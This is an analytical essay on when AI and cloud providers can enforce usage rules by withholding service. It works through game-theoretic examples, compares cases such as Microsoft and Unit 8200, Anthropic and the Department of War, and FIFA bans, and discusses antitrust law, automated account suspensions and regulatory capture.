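In a hypothetical example, a customer plans three years ahead. Its current AI service is worth 100 a year to it after the bill. The best rival's service is worth 95 a year, and switching has a one-time cost of 10. The customer also has a use for the service that its provider forbids and the rival allows, which brings in another 20 a year.

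| | One provider withdraws | All providers withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the provider is certain to find out | 3 × 5 + 10 = 25 | 3 × 100 = 300 |
| Expected loss at a 50% chance of detection | 12.5 | 150 |
| Gain from the forbidden use | 3 × 20 = 60 | 60 |
| The customer's better choice | break the rule | obey it |

The table assumes that withdrawal comes at the start, and that the customer keeps its gain of 60 even after a joint withdrawal, perhaps by using its own machines. If it kept less, the joint threat would be even stronger.

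Better detection does not help a provider acting alone, because even a customer certain to be caught would lose only 25, less than the 60 it gains by breaking the rule. Detection matters a great deal when providers act as a group. If the chance of detection falls below 20%, the expected loss from a joint withdrawal is less than 60, and the customer gains by breaking the rule. Late discovery has a similar effect. If the providers find out only after two years, they can take away just the third year's 100. At a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss is then 50, so the customer breaks the rule. Unit 8200 had been working with Microsoft's engineers for more than three years when the Guardian described its recordings.

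A lone provider can still prevent breaches that are worth little to the customer. If the forbidden use brought in 5 a year, the customer would gain 15 over three years, so it would comply if it were certain to be caught and lose 25. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss would fall to 12.5 and the customer would take the risk.

### What withdrawal costs the provider

Suppose the provider earns a profit of 20 a year from this customer. If it withdraws, it gives up 60 over three years, unless it can sell the capacity to somebody else. If there is also a one in four chance that the customer retaliates and costs the provider 200, the expected loss rises from 60 to 110. The provider would then expect to lose more than four times as much as the customer, so the customer has good reason to doubt the threat.

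In a joint boycott, the customer can also pay a provider to serve it anyway. If the customer obeys the rule, it gets 300 from its present service. If it finds one willing rival, it gets 275 after the cost of moving, plus 60 from the forbidden use, for a total of 335. It would therefore pay the rival up to 35 above the normal price, and the rival would earn its ordinary profit as well. At the same profit of 20 a year, the group would need a penalty of at least 95 to keep that rival in the boycott, even if competition law allowed the agreement.

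Retaliation was a larger danger to Anthropic than losing the contract. The contract was worth less than 1% of the company's annual revenue, which was running at $14 billion in February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The government's measures together threatened several billion dollars. Publicity made up for some of this. Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States the day after Hegseth's announcement, and some users reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's deal.

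Employees at Anthropic's rivals saw the coordination problem. Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" (Fortune, 2026), which accused officials of trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in" (quoted in HRD's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*). On 27 February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company shared Anthropic's limits (Axios, *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026). But neither the signatories nor Altman could bind the other companies, and OpenAI made its own deal anyway. By 1 May xAI, Google and six other companies had agreed to supply the department's classified systems.

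### The cases compared

Switching to another AI model takes longer than installing it. A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on secure military networks, told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that replacing the model itself was simple. The Pentagon then had to rebuild the tools around it and get security approval for the replacement. Staff who knew Claude's typical mistakes had to learn another model's. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that they would keep checking for the old errors and miss new ones.

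The table compares the cases on the conditions in the example. Its ratings of dependence and retaliation are rough judgements. "Customer" includes developers, athletes and national federations.

| Who withheld from whom | Substitutes | Time to switch | Provider's dependence on the customer | Customer's ability to retaliate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft from Unit 8200 | Amazon, Google, own servers | Days for data, longer for tools | Low | Moderate: took other work elsewhere | Some services ended; no evidence that the surveillance stopped |
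| Anthropic from the Department of War | OpenAI, Google, xAI and others | Months | Low | Very high | Department kept its demand and excluded Anthropic |
| SpaceX from Anthropic (threat) | Other clouds, new AMD chips | Probably more than the 90 days' notice | High | Moderate: could stop renting | Threat not carried out |
| Apple from Grok (threat) | Website, X, Android | None needed | Low | Moderate: already suing | xAI changed the app; some abuse continued |
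| Apple from ICEBlock, at officials' demand | Very few | No equal replacement | Low | Low | App Store distribution ended |
| Nvidia from clouds with many Chinese renters | Resold or smuggled chips, Huawei | Varies | Low for each buyer | Low | Sellers tightened terms; effect on renters unknown |
| Microsoft from the ICC's prosecutor, under US sanctions | Proton Mail, openDesk | At once for email, years for the court | Low | Low | Prosecutor lost his account; the court began to leave Microsoft |
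| Microsoft from Nayara, after EU sanctions | Rediff for email | Days for email | Low | High: an Indian court | Service restored within 12 days |
| Anthropic from users of Fable 5, on US orders | Older Claude models, rivals | Same day | High | Low | Controls lifted after 18 days; Anthropic added a filter |
| Sports bodies from Russia, over doping data | None for the Olympics | Not possible | Low | Moderate: controlled the evidence | Law changed in 2026; lost evidence not recovered |
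| FIFA from India | None | Not possible | Low | Low | Court dissolved its committee in eight days |
| FIFA from Pakistan | None | Not possible | Low | Low | Occupiers gave way after over a year; new constitution in under four weeks in 2025 |
| FIFA and UEFA from Russia, over Ukraine | None | Not possible | Low | Low | War continued |
| Skating union from athletes (threat) | Rival events without the Olympics | Not possible for the Olympics | Low for each athlete | High: EU competition law | Union lost in court |

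Substitutes explain much of this pattern, but not why Apple got further with Grok than Microsoft did with Unit 8200. xAI could keep nearly all of its product while blocking one kind of image. For Unit 8200, obeying Microsoft's rule would have meant giving up a system it considered central to its work. xAI's breach was closer to the one worth 5 a year in the example. Apple could also easily see whether xAI had complied.

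Russia's two exclusions differ in the same way. The government gave up little by amending an anti-doping law, though the change still took years. Ending the war would have meant abandoning its main foreign policy, which mattered more to it than any football tournament.

### One world championship and several clouds

FIFA does not need to organise a boycott among competitors. The World Cup is valuable because nearly every country wants to win it, so a rival tournament might be worth 5 to a national team, whereas a rival cloud is worth 95 to its customer. A team excluded from the World Cup would then lose almost as much as if every tournament excluded it.

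When a football or anti-doping body excludes someone, its other members must enforce the exclusion too, much as members of the Hanseatic League could not trade with a town under boycott. But when Microsoft disabled services used by the Israeli military's Unit 8200, Amazon and Google had no duty even to ask why the military wanted more storage.

Fixed dates also make sporting bans more effective, because a country that misses a World Cup cannot play the matches later. A cloud customer that loses a week of service, by contrast, can usually catch up if it still has its data.

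Even a sports body's monopoly depends on the people who make its competition worth watching. The Super League could have become a real substitute if its clubs and their fans had stayed with it.

In AI, the nearest equivalent to a single championship is a model that does something no rival can. Anthropic had something close to this with Mythos, which officials wanted even while they excluded the company. Such a lead is valuable, but it lasts only until another developer catches up, whereas FIFA has organised the only men's World Cup since 1930.

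### Ending one's part, stopping the practice, deterring others

A provider that can identify the accounts involved in a practice can stop contributing to it, even without leverage over the customer. Microsoft did this only in part, since it kept supplying the rest of the Israeli military. A company may reasonably withdraw solely to end its own involvement, just as a doctor may refuse to assist at an execution that will go ahead anyway. Its staff no longer help with the work and it reduces its legal risk, but it does not necessarily protect anyone.

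Withholding a service stops a practice only if the customer has no other worthwhile way to continue it. If Unit 8200 rebuilt its system elsewhere, Microsoft made the surveillance more expensive for a time, but the people under surveillance gained nothing.

Anthropic's refusal is harder to judge, because it concerned ways the department might use Claude in future. Scientific American reports that OpenAI first accepted the department's terms, then hastily added protections against surveillance after a backlash from staff and the public. If those protections hold, Anthropic helped get one of its two limits into a competitor's agreement. It did so through publicity, since the department had already shown it could manage without Claude.

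Deterrence depends on what future customers expect. Suppose a publicised exclusion raises another customer's estimate of the chance of detection from 10% to 30%. In the example, its expected loss from a joint withdrawal rises from 30 to 90, which is more than the 60 it would gain by breaking the standard, so it complies. If only one provider would withdraw, the expected loss rises from 2.5 to just 7.5, and the customer still breaks the standard.

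Customers can also make themselves harder to exclude, either by signing a contract like Israel's with Google and Amazon or by moving to their own systems. They can do either without giving up a forbidden use.

A powerful customer can also deter providers from insisting on safeguards. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling against Anthropic. They argued that no developer can keep a promise to build AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. OpenAI's added protections are some evidence against this prediction. But OpenAI added them while the dispute was in the news and its own users were leaving, and a small developer negotiating in private could not point to similar pressure.

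## When private enforcement is legitimate and when it is capture

OpenAI added protections against surveillance to its military contract because its staff and users objected. The protections did not come from a vote or a legislative debate. Whether that is a problem depends on what gives a private company the right to set rules for its customers, including elected governments.

### Why a company may refuse

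The simplest argument for the legitimacy of private enforcement is that a business can choose its customers. American law has accepted this since *United States v. Colgate* (1919), in which the Supreme Court said that a manufacturer acting alone, and not trying to create a monopoly, may decide whom to deal with and announce in advance when it will refuse. According to Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026), limits on use are also extremely common in technology, where sellers often rule out certain countries or industries.

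A provider's freedom to choose its customers is easy to defend when the customers it refuses can go elsewhere. Anthropic's refusal left the Department of War with plenty of willing suppliers, so Anthropic was deciding only its own conduct. A sole supplier that refuses also decides what the customer can do, which is one reason the law has long made railways and telephone companies serve anyone who pays. A refusal is therefore easy to justify when customers can readily switch providers, but it rarely changes much. A provider whose customers have no alternative can enforce its standards by refusing them, but it needs a better reason than the right to choose its customers.

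The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, supply a better reason. They do not legally bind companies, and they reserve the word "duty" for states, giving companies a "responsibility" to respect human rights. Under the principles, a company should not cause abuses or contribute to them. If a business partner commits an abuse that is directly linked to the company's product, the company should try to prevent or reduce it, even if it did not contribute to it. It should use whatever leverage it has over the partner and, if that is too little, seek more, for instance by working with others. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after assessing whether leaving would itself harm people's rights.

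Under these principles, Microsoft had reason to act on Unit 8200's recordings whatever its own terms said. The last step also supports a narrow cut-off, because a cloud company that punished an army by shutting down the same country's hospitals could easily do more harm than good.

The principles cover internationally recognised human rights, so they do not support every rule a provider might write. They would not justify a ban on cryptocurrency mining, for example. They only partly fit Anthropic's limit on surveillance, because the limit protects Americans and everyone has a right to privacy.

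Companies can also point to gaps in the law. Amodei argued that surveillance law did not anticipate AI, and Apple could act against Grok while lawmakers were still drafting bans. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) notes Anthropic's view that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or deploy. But legislators sometimes leave a practice legal because they considered a ban and rejected it. A company that then bans the practice is overruling them as far as its power extends. Its case is much stronger when the legislature has not yet considered the question.

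### Mandate, power and shifting rules

Critics reply, as the Department of War did to Anthropic, that nobody elected the managers who write these rules.

A company needs a mandate to command other people, but it can decline to help them without one, just as a printer can turn down a pamphlet without anyone's vote. Governments' mandates also have limits. Palestinians in the West Bank cannot vote in Israeli elections, so Israel's defence ministry has no mandate from most of the people whose calls Unit 8200 recorded. Microsoft had no mandate from them either, but its refusal did not override a decision they had taken part in.

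A more serious worry is that a private body could force an elected government to do what it wants, as FIFA did when India's Supreme Court dissolved its own committee. A cloud company that hosted most of a country's ministries might be able to do something similar. The United States, whose officials have pressed this objection hardest, has little to fear because it can buy elsewhere, pass a law or give the company an order, as it did with Fable 5. A small country that rents all its computing from foreign providers can do much less.

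The complaint that companies change their rules at will is the hardest one for defenders of private enforcement to answer. Google can rewrite its cloud terms with 30 days' notice, Microsoft publicly sharpened its rule on surveillance on the day it opened its second review, and Musk never wrote a rule. A provider can fix this only by giving up some of its power, for example by writing the rule into the contract and letting an outsider settle disputes. It would then react more slowly to new harms. In January 2026, Apple had no explicit rule on intimate images made without consent, and few people would have wanted it to wait for one before acting.

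A single provider's refusal seems fairly easy to justify if the provider is declining to help cause serious harm to outsiders, under a rule the customer could have read beforehand. Refusal is harder to justify when several providers act together.

### Dresses and telephone wires

The Guiding Principles encourage companies to gain leverage by working with others, but American antitrust law often forbids such cooperation. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification.

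In the 1930s, American makers of women's clothes wanted to stop competitors from copying their designs and selling the copies for less. Neither copyright nor patents protected the designs, so the makers wrote their own rule against "style piracy" and enforced it through the Fashion Originators' Guild. Its 176 garment manufacturers refused to supply any shop that sold copies. The Guild sent inspectors into shops, listed disobedient retailers on red cards, and fined members who sold to them. About 12,000 retailers joined the scheme, more than half of them only because of threats. Guild members sold over 60% of the women's garments that wholesaled at $10.75 or more, so most shops could hardly do without these suppliers.

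In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order to stop the boycott. The Court held that the FTC was right not to hear evidence that the boycott was reasonable. It also said that the makers could not have banded together to punish copying even if every state had treated it as a legal wrong.

The Guild had its own trial and appeal tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy. The Court counted these tribunals against the boycott because it saw the Guild as "an extra-governmental agency" that made rules for commerce and punished people for breaking them. Stopping copying was a respectable purpose, but the Guild had gone on to regulate the trade more broadly. It limited the discounts its members could give, set rules for the days of special sales and stopped members from supplying people who traded from home.

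Twenty-two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) dealt with a body that did have a public task. Harold Silver's two small securities firms in Dallas did not belong to the Exchange but relied on direct telephone lines to its members for current prices. In February 1959 the Exchange ordered its members to disconnect the lines. Silver telephoned, wrote and travelled to New York to find out why, but officials repeatedly told him their policy was not to give reasons. According to the suit, one of his firms soon stopped operating and the other shrank.

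The Court held that a joint cut-off like this was unlawful per se unless another statute justified it. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 might have justified it, because the Act required exchanges to police their members' conduct. But the Exchange could rely on that duty only as far as the Act's aims required, and refusing Silver an explanation and a chance to reply served none of those aims. The Court reasoned that a hearing discourages unsupported accusations, lets the accused correct false information, and gives judges something to review.

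A fair hearing could have helped the Exchange's legal defense only because Congress had given the Exchange a regulatory duty. The Guild had no such duty, so its tribunals didn't help its defense. Under the EU's test for sports bodies, by contrast, clear criteria and proportionate penalties can do a lot to justify a rule.

The Supreme Court has since softened this law. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), it held that the lack of a hearing does not by itself make an exclusion unlawful. A year later, it said that courts had mostly reserved outright condemnation for powerful firms that boycott customers or suppliers to stop them from dealing with a competitor.

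### What AI companies could agree on

Like the Guild, AI companies that agreed to ban mass surveillance would be policing others without a mandate from Congress. But an intelligence agency does not compete with them, so a court would probably weigh the agreement under the rule of reason instead of condemning it outright.

They could still lose. The 1986 case concerned dentists in Indiana who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, partly because they feared that insurers would misjudge what treatment patients needed. The Court applied the rule of reason and ruled against them. The dentists' argument is uncomfortably close to that of AI companies that withhold a model because they fear what the customer will do with it. Felstead discusses an earlier case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered public safety. The Court rejected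 that defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

In *Silver*, the Court treated the cut-off as joint action even though the Exchange's members had only promised in advance to follow its orders. It also made no difference that the members were still willing to trade with Silver by other means. AI companies therefore could not escape the law just by letting an industry body decide, or by refusing one forbidden use while selling the customer everything else.

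Felstead mainly discusses an agreement to pause AI development, which would restrict output much more than a ban on one use, so his warnings apply less strongly here. But a company that lost an antitrust suit could owe three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to. If the excluded customer were the Department of War, the Justice Department would have to decide whether to prosecute companies for boycotting another part of the federal government.

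Companies face much less antitrust risk if they adopt the same limit separately, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. Altman seemed to have this in mind on 27 February, when he spoke of red lines that other companies "also independently agree with", according to OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). A lawyer trying to prove an agreement would prefer to quote his memo of the previous evening, obtained by Axios, in which he called the dispute "an issue for the whole industry". Courts can infer a secret agreement when each company turns down business that it would refuse only if it knew the others would too. That inference would have been difficult in 2026, since Anthropic's rivals took the business.

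Advertising is a recent example of the same problem. In April 2026 the FTC accused large advertising agencies of using their trade associations to set common "brand safety" standards. Websites that carried what the agencies considered misinformation risked losing advertising altogether. WPP, Publicis and Dentsu settled, and FTC officials later reached a similar proposed settlement with Havas. According to Proskauer's *FTC Focus Ad Deal Signals Viewpoint Suppression Is a Risk*, an agency may still follow an exclusion list that one advertiser expressly requests, but may not offer that list to its other clients. The agencies settled, so the FTC's theory was never tested at trial. According to The Verge, a judge had shortly before dismissed a lawsuit by X over the alleged boycott.

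Some AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* contrasts such a slowdown with sharing technical information about threats, which antitrust authorities have treated as generally harmless since a 2014 statement on cybersecurity. An agreement among companies to refuse certain customers is closer to the slowdown.

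Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed official guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A letter would reassure companies somewhat, but it would not stop states or private plaintiffs from suing.

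Felstead thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution, since a company that obeys a legal duty is not conspiring with anyone. A statute would also address the complaint that providers have no mandate to set rules. If Congress banned a particular use of AI, all providers could refuse to support it without having made the rule themselves.

### Automatic suspensions

Providers also suspend too many accounts to hold a hearing for each one. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 230 a day. The reversals equal less than 0.4% of the bans, but this is not the error rate, because many innocent people may never have appealed and one abuser may have lost hundreds of accounts.

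One of the mistakes affected Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, which lost more than 60 Claude accounts at once on 17 April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic mentioned a breach of its usage policy in its email without specifying the rule or what anyone had done. The company could appeal only through an online form. Staff could not access their conversation histories or the tools they had built around Claude.

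Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained on X, and his post spread widely among developers. Access came back after 15 hours, and the suspension was a false positive, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the appeal form or the publicity got Belo its accounts back, but other users said they had been filling in the same form for months without success. If appeals work only for people with an audience, they are a weak safeguard.

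Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* describes a somewhat better process. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can click a button to request a review, and banned users can usually export at least some of their data. But Anthropic does not commit to a deadline for answering.

A month after Belo's suspension, Google Cloud suspended Railway, a company that hosts software for about three million users. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Railway's own account, attributes the suspension to an error by an automated system that affected many accounts. Google restored Railway's access within about ten minutes, but the outage lasted eight hours because disks, servers and networks each had to be restored separately. Software that Railway ran on Amazon's cloud and on its own machines also became unreachable, because the directory used to direct visitors to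 it was hosted at Google.

Reversing the suspension very quickly therefore undid little of the damage. Railway's users could not access their database backups during the outage, and one urgently moved its business to Microsoft's cloud, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026).

Railway says that Google did not contact it beforehand, but TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) reports, without naming a source, that Google had seen a surge of abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users. Railway runs other people's programs, so one of its users might have prompted Google to act, but neither company has said so.

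Railway pays Google an eight-figure sum every year and could call its account manager. Customers without an account manager can wait longer. In 2024 Google promised to answer appeals over malware warnings within two business days, which would be a long time for a company whose whole service was down.

Providers have a good reason to act before asking questions, since a day's warning gives a fraudster another day of free computing. That reason is weaker for an established business with a known address and years of paid bills. For such a customer, a provider could restrict only the suspicious activity and have an employee check the evidence before closing the whole account. The provider would have to pay for more staff, but Railway and Belo suffered much larger losses from errors they apparently had no part in.

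### Four kinds of capture

Capture benefits someone, and nobody seems to have gained from the suspensions of Railway and Belo. A conflict of interest or outside pressure does not by itself prove capture. A useful test is whether the provider would have treated any other customer the same way for the same conduct. The evidence for this tends to take different forms depending on who benefits.

A provider that bends a rule to help its own business will usually exempt its own products or partners. If SpaceX applied Musk's harm test to Claude but not to Grok, the motive would be fairly plain. Other cases are less obvious. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to Project Glasswing, a consortium of more than 40 companies, to repair weaknesses in important software. Madhavi Singh, writing on the competition-policy site ProMarket, warns that members such as Google and CrowdStrike could secure their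 products before smaller rivals could, and notes that nobody had explained how Anthropic chose them. But Anthropic had a serious safety reason to restrict the model, and it admitted Google, a direct competitor. The arrangement would start to look like capture if members used Mythos to improve their products in ways unrelated to security.

Capture by the provider's government is easiest to recognise when the company acts soon after an official's demand, without any new finding about the customer, and then cites a rule that barely fits. Apple's removal of ICEBlock has all three features. Sanctions such as those on Karim Khan differ because the government openly gives an order under its own law.

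A large customer usually wants the provider not to enforce its standards, so outsiders trying to detect capture have to look for exceptions that smaller customers cannot get. Israel's Nimbus contract is the clearest example, especially since the public learned of its terms only from leaks. Special terms for a government can be legitimate. Anthropic let the Department of War do things it forbids ordinary customers, and an intelligence agency needs to analyse intelligence. Such terms are easier to trust when the provider publishes them and keeps the limits that protect third parties.

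Influence from pressure groups is the hardest to judge, because campaigners often find evidence that a provider lacks. A group has captured a rule if the provider acts on the group's accusations without checking them, or punishes the group's targets and ignores others who did the same. Apple and Google's removal of apps that watchdogs had named is better described as weak enforcement than as capture. Many similar apps stayed on sale, but the named apps broke written rules, and removing them protected the women those rules were meant to protect.

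Each side in a dispute can accuse the other of capture. The FTC said the advertising agencies were punishing political views. MediaPost's *FTC* reports that NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, sued the FTC for pressuring an advertising agency and blamed lobbying by Newsmax, a channel it rates well below Fox News. If NewsGuard is right, Newsmax was using the FTC against a standard that the FTC called biased.

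### Procedure in the main cases

The first table compares who wrote the rule, how clear it was, what evidence the enforcer had and what might have biased its judgement. The entries are brief judgements, and those for several cases are tentative because the enforcer has published too little.

| Case | Author of the rule | Clarity | Evidence | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Microsoft | Fair; clearest public wording came late | Business records, press reports | Valuable customer |
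| Department of War and Anthropic | The department, using two statutes | Contract term clear; statutes disputed | Four-page memo | Memo's author was negotiating the contract |
| SpaceX and Anthropic (threat) | Musk | Very low | None required | Competing model, large rent |
| Apple and Grok (threat) | Apple | Low until October 2026 | Apple's own review | Commission, lawsuit by Musk's companies |
| Apple and ICEBlock | Apple, at officials' demand | Rule barely fitted | Information from law enforcement | Fear of the government |
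| Nvidia and neoclouds | Nvidia, under political pressure | Clear number, apparently only spoken | Inspections, phone calls | Needs Washington's goodwill |
| Microsoft and Karim Khan | US government | Scope disputed | Sanctions list | Court was prosecuting an American ally |
| Microsoft and Nayara | European Union | Effect on software disputed | Sanctions list | Microsoft feared EU penalties |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | No specific details | Amazon's report; perhaps more | Amazon is an investor and a rival |
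| WADA and Russia | Sports bodies and governments | High | Forensic comparison of data | Fairly low |
| FIFA and India | FIFA's members | Fairly high | Public court orders | FIFA was defending its own authority |
| Skating union and athletes (threat) | Skating union | Low; union had discretion | Entry in a rival event | Union sells its own events |
| Google and Railway | Google | Breach never explained | Automated flag | None known |
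| Anthropic and Belo | Anthropic | No specific rule named | Probably an automated flag | None known |

The second table covers how the enforcer treated the excluded party.

| Case | Notice | Hearing | Proportion | Appeal | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | With the decision | Talks, at or after the cut-off | Narrow | None outside Microsoft | None published |
| Department of War and Anthropic | Three-day ultimatum | Negotiation only | Courts disagree | Federal courts | Unclear |
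| SpaceX and Anthropic (threat) | 90 days by contract | None promised | Could take everything | None promised | None stated |
| Apple and Grok (threat) | Yes, in private | Yes, over several versions | Mild | Within Apple | Fix the app |
| Apple and ICEBlock | None known | None known | Full removal | Within Apple; suit against officials | Apple's choice |
| Nvidia and neoclouds | Before new contracts | None known | Broad, based on nationality | None known | Change the mix of customers |
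| Microsoft and Karim Khan | Probably some | None known | Whole account | American courts, with difficulty | End of sanctions |
| Microsoft and Nayara | None, says Nayara | None known | All services | Indian court | Restored after it sued |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None for customers | None for customers | Very broad | No clear route | Anthropic negotiated |
| WADA and Russia | Weeks, after years of warnings | Full, before the penalty | Court halved the term | Swiss courts, on narrow grounds | Written conditions |
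| FIFA and India | Nine days' warning | Talks only | All international football | Sports court | Two stated conditions |
| Skating union and athletes (threat) | Published rule | Not tested | Up to a life ban | Sports court; EU complaint | End of a fixed ban |
| Google and Railway | Disputed | None before | Whole account | Support ticket, account manager | Access in ten minutes, service in eight hours |
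| Anthropic and Belo | None | None before | All accounts | Online form | Restored after 15 hours |

Only Russia was heard by an outside tribunal before being penalized, and its case was the slowest. None of the technology companies offered an appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic and Nayara got independent judges only because they could go to ordinary courts, where a customer whose contract allows termination without a reason may have little to argue.

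A procedure that is good for the excluded party can harm the people the rule protects, as Apple's patience with xAI did. When the harm is continuing, it is probably fairer for the company enforcing the rule to suspend the harmful feature immediately, explain why, and hear the developer's response within days. If they still disagree, someone outside the company would decide.
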